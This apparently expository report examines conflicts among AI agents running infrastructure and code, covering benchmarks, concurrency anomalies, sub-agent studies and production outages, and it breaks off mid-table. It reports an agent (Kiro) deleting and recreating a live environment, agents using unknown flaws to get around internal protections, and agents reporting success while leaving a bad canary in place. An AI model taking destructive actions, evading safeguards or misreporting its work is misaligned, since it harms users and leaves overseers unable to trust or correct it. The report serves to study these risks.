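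The engineer has also built a separate agent that runs with his permissions and automatically raises or lowers feature flags while it watches a new release. If the on-call agent could change flags too, the two might work against each other. In the published account, the on-call agent only diagnoses the problem, and a person decides whether to change the flag.

Agents have more freedom in benchmarks, where they can't harm real users. The AIOpsLab benchmark gives them a command shell, Kubernetes access and monitoring data, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). *AOI* (2026) reports that only 13 of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks involve a repair. In the others, the agent has to detect, locate or explain a fault.

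*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets agents run any command in Kubernetes' command-line tool. Its 90 problems include a retry storm triggered by a brief strain on the processor. The affected application receives 3,000 requests a second, waits only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retries 30 times. Repairs succeeded in 40.4 to 78.5 percent of cases, depending on the agent and the model. When a failure had several causes, agents tended to stop after finding some of them. Both benchmarks evaluate one agent system at a time, so their scores don't show what happens when separately built agents repair the same cluster.

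A single repair can disturb what many other controllers measure. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, analysed request records from the Chinese company Alibaba and calculated that restarting one service affected a median of eight services and at most 177. Bindschaedler also tested repair agents on small applications. Agents with unrestricted infrastructure commands caused harm in 90 percent of live tests. They caused none when they could only propose actions from a list of seven and ordinary software checked each proposal before carrying it out. The planning agents in that system ran on GPT-4, an old model, so the 90 percent figure is a poor guide to current agents. The tests do show that an agent can do damage even when there is no other agent to conflict with.

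### A conflict between three agents

The following example extends the theory to AI agents by inference, and its numbers are invented. It uses the same three kinds of agent as Vaccaro's scenario in SiliconANGLE.

A company has servers in two regions, East and West, and each server can handle 100 requests a second. In East, a scaling agent tries to keep the load below 80 requests a second per server, and a cost agent removes servers when the load falls below 50. A routing agent sends traffic to whichever region is answering faster. East starts with ten servers and a total of 900 requests a second, and West starts with ten servers and a total of 500.

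| Step | Action | Requests in East | Servers in East | Load per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaling agent sees a high load and orders five servers | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | The routing agent sees slow answers and moves 500 requests to West | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | The five new servers start | 400 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | The cost agent sees idle servers and removes nine | 400 | 6 | 67 |
| 5 | West is now slow, so the routing agent moves the 500 requests back | 900 | 6 | 150 |

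East is now badly overloaded, although the two regions together can handle 1,600 requests a second and receive only 1,400. The scaling agent orders more servers, the routing agent moves traffic away again, and the cycle can start over.

The agents' goals don't conflict. At a steady 900 requests a second, any number of servers from 12 to 18 would satisfy both the scaling agent and the cost agent. The problem comes from the order of events, as it did on the gaming platform, and the same remedy should help. The cost agent could mark servers for removal but leave them running until the traffic has stayed in place for longer than the routing agent needs to move it back.

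Guaranteeing that this works would be harder with AI agents. The theory requires that a component's own actions never increase its potential, but an agent that misdiagnoses a fault can make its own problem worse. The delay rule also depends on knowing the longest time that other actions can take, and a language model may take seconds one time and minutes another, or choose a different repair altogether. Agents that act on stale reads can also produce results that no serial order of their actions would, as in the canary case.

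An AI agent might also avoid the conflict more easily than a simple controller could. It could look up recent changes, notice that the routing agent had moved the traffic three minutes earlier, and wait. An experiment would have to show how often agents do this without being told to.

### Should agents be on call?

In August 2026, two engineers argued in public about how much of this work to give to agents. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) wants agents to respond first to production problems and be able to page a human when they can't work something out. He is building a product, Polylane, for this purpose.

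Tane argues that companies set their alarms to go off only for fairly serious problems because each alarm may wake an engineer. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could also look into weak signals, such as a 3 percent rise in response times. It would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate real problems by testing several hypotheses at once, and propose a fix with the evidence attached. Agents could check new code for production risks in the same way before release. Tane thinks companies must make this change because agents now write code faster than people can investigate what it breaks.

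A day later, Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), which treats an on-call agent as an automated control system. The more situations such a system has to handle, the more complex it must be, which is a good reason to use an AI agent. But that complexity also makes its behaviour harder for people to understand when something goes wrong.

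Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents successfully, but he fears that when an incident is too difficult for them, they will try several repairs and make things worse before anyone calls a human. Engineers would then have to untangle the original fault from the effects of the repairs, possibly while the agents continued to intervene. As evidence that agents can surprise people, he cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal protections. The incidents support that general point, but they weren't failed repairs.

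Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about what happens after an investigation. Tane writes that an engineer should accept or reject each proposed fix, which would prevent much of what Hochstein fears. But Tane also wants software that "fixes what it can", and his diagram of the process allows "automation or pull request" (a pull request is a proposed code change for others to review). Automation would give agents the permission to act that Hochstein's scenario requires.

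Anthropic's experience supports Tane on investigation, although the company sells the agent and admits that the agent's first diagnosis isn't always right. The evidence on repairs is less encouraging, since even the most successful agent that Clark and colleagues tested failed to repair about a fifth of the problems. Newer models may do better, but a success rate alone can't settle the dispute because it doesn't separate failed repairs that changed nothing from those that made the outage worse.

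Tane's proposal to watch for weaker signals could also make conflicts between agents more common. A 3 percent rise in response times may be the start of a fault or the temporary effect of another agent's repair. An agent that responds to a repair's temporary effect is behaving like Ford's power optimizer. This is an inference, and it applies only if the agent acts on what it finds.

For companies that want to start, Tane suggests giving an agent read-only access and letting it investigate their noisiest alert for two weeks, while engineers count how often they reach a conclusion the agent missed. This would fairly test the agent's diagnoses but not Hochstein's prediction, because an agent that can't change anything can't make an incident worse.

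## Concurrent changes to code and configuration

Agents that edit code and settings can spoil each other's work even when nothing is overloaded or needs repair. An agent usually reads some files, reasons about them for a while and then writes its change. If another agent edits those files in the meantime, the change may be incompatible with the new versions. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because many programs read and change the same records at once. They call the resulting errors anomalies.

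### Three anomalies

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stale read with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of helper functions, utils.py, and begins a new feature in main.py that calls one of them, f_A. Before A finishes, agent B tidies utils.py and renames f_A to func_A. When A saves its work, main.py calls f_A, which no longer exists.

A careful agent B would have updated every call to the old name, but it couldn't update a call that A hadn't written yet. If the agents had worked one after the other, either order would have been fine, because B would have found A's new call and changed it, or A would have read the new name.

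The broken call is fairly easy to catch because the program fails as soon as someone runs that code. A stale setting can be harder to notice. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one agent writes a program that connects to the addresses listed in a configuration file while a second agent updates the list. The program may work as long as the old servers keep running, and fail only when someone switches them off. Agents can also act on stale messages, for instance by starting work on a plan just before a correction arrives.

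In a lost update, one agent's change erases another's. Suppose two agents read the same version of utils.py. The first fixes a bug, saves the whole file, and reports the bug fixed. The second speeds up a different function and saves its own copy of the whole file, which still contains the bug. The second save undoes the fix, and neither agent gets an error.

Write skew happens when two changes are each valid on their own but together break a rule. Suppose a company has a nightly and a continuous backup of its database and requires at least one to be on at all times. A cost-saving agent sees that the continuous backup is on and pauses the nightly one. Meanwhile, an upgrade agent sees that the nightly backup is on and pauses the continuous one. Both agents checked the rule, but both backups are now paused. Neither agent overwrote the other's change, so a tool that looks only for two changes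 to the same setting would miss the problem.

### How reasoning time widens the window

Conventional programs can suffer all three anomalies, and the AWS outage of October 2025 began with a check that had gone out of date. Agents are more exposed because much more time passes between their reads and writes.

A simple formula gives an idea of the effect. Let *k* be the number of other agents, *λ* the average rate at which each of them changes something the first agent has read, and *T* the time since the read. The chance that one other agent makes no such change in that time is exp(−*λT*). If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them does is exp(−*kλT*), so the chance of at least one change is:

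1 − exp(−*kλT*)

If 20 other agents each make one relevant change an hour on average, the chance of at least one such change is about 0.6 percent within one second, 28 percent within one minute and 96 percent within ten minutes.

Agents also tend to read a lot, and Lyu and colleagues note that they search whole code repositories and list everything in a cluster. If an agent reads ten times as many files and each is equally likely to change, *λ* is ten times as high, and the chance reaches 96 percent after one minute.

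The formula assumes that changes come at a steady average rate and that agents act independently, which may not hold for real agents. If one alert sets off several agents, they will all make changes while the others are still relying on what they read, so the formula will underestimate the risk. Agents that work on separate parts of a large codebase may rarely change anything the others have read, so adding more of them would add little risk.

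The formula also counts harmless changes, such as when one agent adds a line to a log that another has read. Yang and colleagues argue that as the number of agents grows, conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. That is true if harmless changes count as conflicts, but a good model could avoid many of the harmful ones by rereading important files just before it writes. This would cut *T* from the length of the whole task to a few seconds.

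### The canary on the bad image

Reading again isn't always enough, as Lyu and colleagues found when they measured a canary case on a live Kubernetes cluster. The table shows the actions of a repair agent, which had to fix three services on a bad image, and a release agent, which was preparing a canary of one of those services, geo.

| Second | Event | Geo's image | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|
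| 0 | The faulty update is in place | bad | no canary yet |
| between 0 and 4.5 | The repair agent lists the services and finds three to fix | bad | no canary yet |
| 4.5 | The release agent reads geo's image | bad | no canary yet |
| 6.1 | The release agent creates the canary | bad | bad |
| 8.2 | The repair agent fixes the three services | good | bad |

Both agents reported success. The canary was set to run no copies until the test release, so it raised no alarm. Without intervention, the release would have put the bad image back into service by sending customers' requests to it.

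The result isn't serializable, because running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have produced a different result. If the repair agent had gone first, the release agent would have copied the good image. If the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found the canary in its list as a fourth service to fix.

The agents' reads also show why no serial order fits. The release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the release agent would have to come first. But the repair agent made its list before the canary existed, so it would also have to come first. Database theory represents each such requirement as an arrow from one participant to the other. If the arrows form a cycle, as they do here, no serial order can satisfy all the requirements.

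A common precaution is to give each agent its own files or objects to write. Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructs teams of agents to work on separate sets of files. This prevents lost updates, but it would not have helped the two agents on the cluster, which already wrote to separate objects, or the agents in the function-rename example, which wrote to different files. Lyu and colleagues write, "Partitioning constrains writes; the bug is in reads." Separating the reads too would have prevented the conflict, but the release agent had to read geo's image to do its job.

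Rechecking geo just before creating the canary would not have helped the release agent either. Geo was still on the bad image when the agent created the canary at 6.1 seconds, and the agent's information became outdated only afterwards. The formula above would miss this conflict if *T* ended when the agent wrote its change. *T* has to cover the whole period in which the canary is supposed to match geo.

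Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would not have acted differently. That seems too strong, because the repair agent's closing check listed the new canary and the agent decided it was not part of the incident. Its task was to find every affected service, so a more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image and fixed it. The release agent could have caught the problem only by checking again after it finished.

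The two tasks took 31.8 seconds in parallel and 50.2 seconds one after the other. Running them in parallel saved about 18 seconds but introduced an error that someone would have to find later.

This was one of ten pairs of tasks in the experiment. Five pairs were based on tasks from AIOpsLab and five on tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office. These tasks don't normally interfere with each other, so the researchers wrote a second task for each one that would produce a known anomaly. They ran each pair ten times with a low-cost model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13 percent of the runs ended in a state that would have resulted from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The experiment shows that agents seldom avoid such conflicts by luck, but it doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary work, because the researchers built one into every pair.

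### Parallel sub-agents in long coding tasks

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) looked at tasks that were not designed to cause conflicts. It tested three coding agents that can decide during a task whether to create sub-agents and what to give them. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each agent attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents allowed and once without, for 2,124 runs in total. The model, prompt and time limit were the same both times.

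In 254 of the tasks, the agent had to build or extend a whole program. In the other 100, from SWE-bench Verified, it only had to fix one known issue in existing code. The table compares SWE-bench Verified with LoopsBench, the benchmark with the largest programs.

| Tasks fully solved | SWE-bench Verified, without sub-agents | SWE-bench Verified, with sub-agents | LoopsBench, without sub-agents | LoopsBench, with sub-agents |
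|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71% | 71% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code | 83% | 59% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 59% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On the small tasks, sub-agents did not help Codex, and the other two agents performed much worse with them. On LoopsBench, they helped two of the three agents, but the sample had only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's gain was just four more solved tasks. Over all 354 tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. Claude Code's and Kimi Code's losses were statistically significant, but Codex's gain was not.

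The agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them. They also took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, even though parallel work is partly meant to save time.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were allowed and compared each with the same agent's run without them. Two people independently labelled every run. They found 804 coordination problems in 650 of the runs.

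| Category | Typical problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | One agent overwrites another's files | 267 | 33.2% |
| Management of running sub-agents | Time runs out before a sub-agent finishes | 233 | 29.0% |
| Division of work | Too many sub-agents use up the time available | 229 | 28.5% |
| Passing on information | A sub-agent doesn't receive all the requirements | 75 | 9.3% |

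Most of the first category, 213 problems, involved agents writing to the same or related files at the same time. In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program when a sub-agent replaced two of its files with a differently organized version. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two versions. In a Claude Code run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data, and one unknowingly continued with the other's data. Another sub-agent replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that records versions of code, so later commands in that run used the altered copy.

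Many of the other problems had little to do with shared files. Kimi Code divided the job of rebuilding a command-line tool among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the time limit was 40 minutes. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests. Bad planning caused this failure, and giving each sub-agent a private copy of the files would not have prevented it. The number of such failures also depends on the benchmarks' time limits.

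The percentages are shares of the coordination problems, so they leave out ordinary coding mistakes. They also don't show how many runs failed because of a conflict, since some runs had several problems and others recovered. For example, the program that Codex had to reconcile passed its official test.

The three agents also failed in different ways. Simultaneous writes made up 62.9 percent of Codex's coordination problems. For Claude Code, the largest category shown was uneven division of work, at 39.8 percent. The sub-agents in each run worked for a single main agent that could have kept their work separate. Agents from different teams usually have no such coordinator, so they might conflict more often when they need the same files, though this is an inference from the study rather than a result.

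Li and colleagues then examined 131 cases in which sub-agents led to a better or much faster result, and found three situations in which they helped. In one, the sub-agents did separate parts of the job that fitted together. For example, Kimi Code had eight sub-agents prepare supporting files and checks while it wrote the central algorithm, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds.

Sub-agents also helped by trying a different solution. Codex and a sub-agent each built a replacement for a game program, and Codex combined the best parts of both. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, whereas Codex's attempt without sub-agents didn't build. In other cases, a sub-agent checked the work independently and found something the main agent had missed, such as a mathematical requirement for breaking a badly made digital signature in a security exercise.

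The researchers picked these cases for their good results, so we can't tell from them how often the same approach fails. A few of the results may also be partly luck, since each agent attempted each task only once in each mode. In 46 of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, using sub-agents saved at least a fifth of the time.

### Are most multi-agent failures concurrency failures?

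Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication or coordination are really concurrency problems. They limit this claim to systems in which agents read or change shared state during long periods of reasoning. As support, they cite failure rates from two earlier studies, though neither study reached that conclusion. One of those rates, 67.1 percent, would make concurrency the cause of most failures in the study it comes from.

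*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures from more than 200 tasks into a classification called MAST. About 36.9 percent fell under "inter-agent misalignment". In a later version with 1,642 recorded runs, the share was 32.3 percent. System design problems were more common in both versions, at 41.8 and 44.2 percent.

MAST's misalignment category covers agents that restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift away from the task, withhold information, ignore what another agent wrote, or act against their own reasoning. Yang and colleagues list stale reads and inconsistent state as the root of these failures, but the most frequent one in the larger version, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen when no other agent is running. A stale read could cause some of the others. MAST has no label for stale reads, though, so the published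 rates can't show how many.

Some of the systems Cemri and colleagues studied could hardly have had such conflicts. Lyu and colleagues name MetaGPT, one of the main systems in that study, as an example of software that runs one agent at a time. Yet they too describe the misalignment category as including agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other, although this is not among the category's six listed types. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how people organize the agents rather than from the limits of any single agent. Better organization could include concurrency control, but it could also mean clearer roles or better checks of the final result.

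The second study, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can solve a problem when each has only part of the data. For example, each agent might receive part of a long list of numbers, and all must report the largest number in the whole list. The researchers classified what went wrong in 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 37.2 percent of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough other agents. In 29.9 percent, agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6 percent, they had all the data but calculated the answer wrongly.

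Yang and colleagues add the first two rates and describe the sum, 67.1 percent, as a share of failures. This is a mistake, because the percentages refer to all 301 runs, including the successful ones, and the sum counts the 67 runs with both problems twice. In total, 135 runs, or 45 percent, had at least one of the two problems. If none of those runs succeeded, they make up about 91 percent of the 148 failures. The correct share of failures could therefore be higher than 67.1 percent, so the argument depends on whether these problems are concurrency failures at all.

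There is some case that they are. Yang and colleagues attribute early answers to missing synchronization barriers, which are points where every agent must wait for the rest. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and a rule against answering before all the data had arrived would probably have helped it. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend formal checkpoints like these. The two papers share three authors, so the new interpretation comes partly from people who know the experiment well.

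The agents in Silo-Bench worked in rounds, all acting at once and seeing each other's messages at the start of the next round. Nobody changed the original data, so an agent's share of it could not go stale while the agent reasoned, although a message from another agent could. In the Silo-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues blame the failures on agents misjudging when they had enough information and combining it incorrectly. Making an agent wait would not correct arithmetic errors it makes after the data arrives.

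Of the three models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse when agents exchanged information through shared files than when they broadcast messages, solving 31.5 percent of tasks with files and 40.4 percent with broadcasts. The other two did slightly better with files. Stale information may therefore not have been the main problem, since one might expect it to make all three models do worse with files.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 problems that developers reported in 21 projects. The most common kind concerned how the software organizes and runs its agents, and the most frequent causes were faults in workflows, in connections to tools and in memory. These categories are broad enough to include conflicts over shared state, but they also cover much simpler errors, such as a manager agent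 sending structured data to a part of the program that expected plain text. The study therefore doesn't show how common conflicts over shared state are.

The coding study by Li and colleagues offers a more direct measure because it has a separate category for shared state. About a third of the problems fell into that category, even though the study counted only coordination problems and every run allowed parallel work. A few problems in other categories also resemble anomalies, such as seven cases in which an agent changed the program after the final check, but counting them would barely change the total. On this evidence, conflicts over shared state are common among parallel coding agents but don't account for most of their coordination failures.

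Yang and colleagues leave a thorough test of their argument to future work. They propose benchmarks that vary how much agents compete for the same resources, since an overall success rate can't distinguish an agent that lacks the skill from one that acted on a stale read. The task pairs on the Kubernetes cluster and in the simulated office already provide a small version of this test. The same agents could do those tasks correctly one after the other, so their failures when working at the same time can be attributed to timing.

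## What has been seen in production so far

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, described the governance of multi-agent systems as "a nascent field with emerging principles but no established standards or mature practices". They illustrated each of their six failure modes with a hypothetical example. Since then, researchers have measured conflicts between agents in test environments, and some accounts from live systems have appeared. The best documented effect is extra load. There is also a prominent but disputed case of damage by a single agent. Public cases of several agents interfering with each other are much harder to find, and some outages that people blamed on AI involved agents only indirectly or not at all.

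### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. Engadget's article summarizes a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people.

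Amazon rejected this account in a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026. The company said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It blamed a role with misconfigured access rights, which it said could have caused the same problem if someone had used any other developer tool or acted manually. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that AI tools had played a part in a second AWS outage.

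The two sides disagree about how long the outage lasted and what to call its cause, but Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times account, the AI tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. The wide permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to do so.

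Amazon is right that such damage doesn't require a language model. In February 2026, a conventional cleanup job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses and caused a six-hour outage, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The Kiro case is still reasonable evidence that one agent with too many permissions can take down a service. Neither side mentions a second agent, so it isn't an example of an emergent failure.

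### Growing load at GitHub

GitHub stores developers' code and runs their automated tests, so it receives much of the work that coding agents produce. In October 2025, it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to prepare for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed the rapid growth of its traffic "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic development. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April.

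In its report for August, GitHub (2026) describes three outages that happened when this traffic reached components with little spare capacity.

On 6 August, a routine update briefly reduced the capacity of a service behind GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other automated jobs. The remaining servers were already close to their limits, and the overload spread to other clusters. As the service recovered, a bug assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run them. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of taking valid ones, which added to the backlog until engineers deployed a fix. The incident lasted almost 11 hours.

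On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. The load balancers there hit their network limits, and logins failed across many services. CyberInsider reports error rates of about 20 percent on the website and the API, and about 50 percent for some downloads. Client software then kept retrying its failed requests, which added traffic during the recovery. Engineers had to block those requests before they could safely restore service, nearly eight hours after the outage began.

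On 26 August, a burst of events reached a GitHub database that was already near its limit. Switching to another copy of the database helped only briefly. The service recovered after engineers manually restricted incoming work and then gradually eased the restriction. GitHub had no automatic way to do this and has promised to add one.

The outages of 6 and 17 August both involved the kind of loop that sustains a metastable failure, but neither loop depended on a model's decisions. The monitoring company StatusCake identifies the client that retried on 17 August as the code editor VS Code, and GitHub treats the retries as a bug in ordinary software.

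Agents probably contributed by using up spare capacity. This is an inference, because GitHub doesn't report how much of the traffic on any of these days came from agents, and "AI-assisted" work includes code that people write with an AI's help. Fedorov blames the company for failing to add capacity in time. The same growth from human developers could have had the same result.

Incidents haven't risen steadily with traffic either. GitHub (2026) counted ten in April, nine in May and five in August, although commits had doubled in the meantime. Oleksy counted two in September (*GitHub availability report*, 2026) and eight in October. GitHub was also adding hardware, including more than three million processor cores. These counts are only a rough guide to reliability because they give a half-hour problem the same weight as a ten-hour outage.

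### Automation that got in its own way

The cases closest to agents interfering with each other come from GitHub's report for May 2026. GitHub doesn't mention an AI agent taking any of the actions that caused them.

On 5 May, an attempt to start more virtual machines hit an internal rate limit. The software didn't recognize the error code it received, so it didn't slow down as it should have. Repair work afterwards left unexpected data in the configuration, which blocked new machines the next day as the load rose. About 17 percent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

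An incident on 7 May is a better example of reasonable actions that combine badly. Engineers were still repairing the damage from an earlier outage when a large database change delayed several replicas (copies of the database). These replicas weren't serving users, but the delay triggered a safeguard that slowed writes to the whole database cluster. This held up the messages that start GitHub's own AI agents. For about two hours, pull requests triggered no new coding sessions, and code review sessions fell by half. GitHub says the safeguard responded correctly. The agents were affected by a conflict between the repair and the safeguard.

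On 26 May, an automated account-review system wrongly suspended the account that GitHub Actions uses to identify itself. For 96 minutes, no newly queued job could start. GitHub has since listed the service accounts that automated systems may not suspend. A single system made this mistake, so it is a weaker example of failure among many agents, but it shows how one automated decision can disable another system's access.

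One reason for the lack of cases with AI agents may be that many operations agents do little except read. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on Amazon's Kiro team, reports that 96.9 percent of the tool calls made by the team's on-call agent only read information. The team can put the remaining calls behind an approval step. In the incident he describes, the agent delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to an engineer. Hochstein's prediction that on-call agents will make difficult incidents worse concerns agents with more freedom.

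Conflicts may also go unreported because they do little visible damage. When two coding agents break each other's work, the usual result may be a failed test that someone fixes the same day, and companies rarely publish post-mortems about failures that small.

### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail teams met to review several recent outages of the company's shopping website and app. Internal documents for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026), which cites CNBC and the Financial Times. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

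Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated and that none involved code written by AI. In one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The error resembles a stale read, but a person took the action. Quinn (2026) points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's reply was its second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks. Amazon's deletion may have removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistaken draft, and outsiders can't tell which without the incident records.

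### The outages of November 2026

After a series of outages within a week in November 2026, many people suspected AI agents or hackers. The table combines details from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

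| Date | Organization | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November (accounts differ) | Microsoft | Email and other work tools failed for about a day | An old bug, a recent server upgrade and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights grounded across the US for over four hours | A router problem and a flood of network traffic |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug |
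| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications failed for 30 minutes | An unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service disrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went offline | Maintenance, including security patches |

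The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause of its outage. A bug, extra traffic and missing capacity had together overwhelmed its servers while they were recovering. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing, but nobody has published evidence of this for any of the seven cases. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages had little in common and that cascading failures have happened for decades.

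The cluster was also less unusual than it seemed. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received nearly six million from the US in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five.

AI had an indirect role in at least one case. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws, including some in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after such patching and that this had happened at the NSA. He also attributed the outages in general to patching on a "much larger scale", which goes further than the companies' own accounts. Microsoft, for example, hasn't said whether the faulty network fix was related to security.

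Even if Clayton is right only about the NSA, hurried patching shows how separate organizations can each act reasonably and still cause trouble together. Each operator has a good reason to patch quickly, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it closes, and Google reports that they now use AI agents to do so. But every update carries a small risk of an outage.

Suppose 1,000 operators each install an update that has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage. On average, five of them will have one. If they spread the work over 50 weeks, that is about one outage every ten weeks. If they all respond to the same warning in the same week, all five happen together. If haste also doubles the risk by cutting testing short, there are ten. (The numbers are invented.)

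Outages that coincide can do more harm than the same number spread over a year, because organizations use each other's services as backups and compete for the same specialists. Outages can coincide without any operator making a bad decision or communicating with the others. A shared warning is enough to synchronize operators, as a returning file server synchronized the clients of the Sprite system. The outages could therefore have a common background cause even though no attacker or faulty component connected them. So far, the evidence for such a cause is strong only for the NSA.

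### Gaps in the evidence

Public reports probably miss many incidents. AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro case but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The details came from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. Without them, the outage might have stayed secret, since no customer had asked Amazon about it. Amazon and GitHub also sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to play down the role of agents in their outages.

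Even a company that wants to count such incidents may not be able to, because agents often act through an engineer's account or a role that people also use. If a log records only the account, an investigator can't tell whether a person or an agent issued a command. It can also be hard to separate human from automated traffic arriving from outside. After an incident in June 2026, GitHub (2026) blocked an unusual pattern of requests and considered separate routes for services that both signed-out users and automated workflows rely on.

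Companies that sell safeguards have the opposite incentive. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the machines they run on, calls the Kiro case a "horror story" and connects it to later incidents in which it estimates Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Amazon says those retail incidents didn't involve AWS. *Enterprise AI Agent Failures Compound Across Systems* (Cross, 2026) promotes a governance product and cites a forecast by research firm Gartner that about 40 percent of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures. The forecast doesn't measure how many failures have already happened.

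In *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), a sponsored VentureBeat article, Cisco's Outshift unit argues that companies need better coordination between agents. The article cites the study by Cemri and colleagues as finding that misaligned goals cause about a third of agent failures. But the study's misalignment category covers much more than conflicting goals, and the failures occurred in benchmark tasks, not in companies' live systems.

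## Coordinating agents that change the same state

Since the 1970s, databases have let many programs change the same records at once without spoiling each other's work, and most proposals for coordinating agents are based on the same methods. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents break two assumptions that database designers could make. One is that a transaction lasts milliseconds, so waiting or starting again takes little time. The other is that the database can hold back a change until it is final, or reverse it.

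### Taking turns and dividing the work

Running one agent at a time prevents stale reads, lost updates and write skew between agents. Each agent either receives the full record of its predecessor's work or starts afresh and reads the current state. Running agents in turn is slower than running them in parallel. In a test of *S-Bus*, a program that coordinates agents' changes to shared text, 16 agents finished in 5.5 seconds when they worked in parallel and 99 seconds when they took turns.

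Agents can keep working in parallel if each has its own files or settings to change. This prevents lost updates but, as the canary case showed, not stale reads. Someone must also know in advance what each agent will need to change, but agents often find that out only while doing the work.

### Separate copies, merged later

Programmers usually each work on a separate copy of the code, then use Git to merge their changes into a main version. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, applied this approach to agents in a system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a job depend on which others, then assigns the parts to "engineer" agents. Each engineer edits its own copy and tests its work before the manager merges it. If the merge fails, the engineer responsible brings in the latest main version and resolves the conflict.

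For comparison, the researchers had the engineers share one folder, and the manager told them which files to leave alone. The table gives the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In PaperBench, agents write the code for a published research paper, and in Commit0-Lite, they write Python libraries.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
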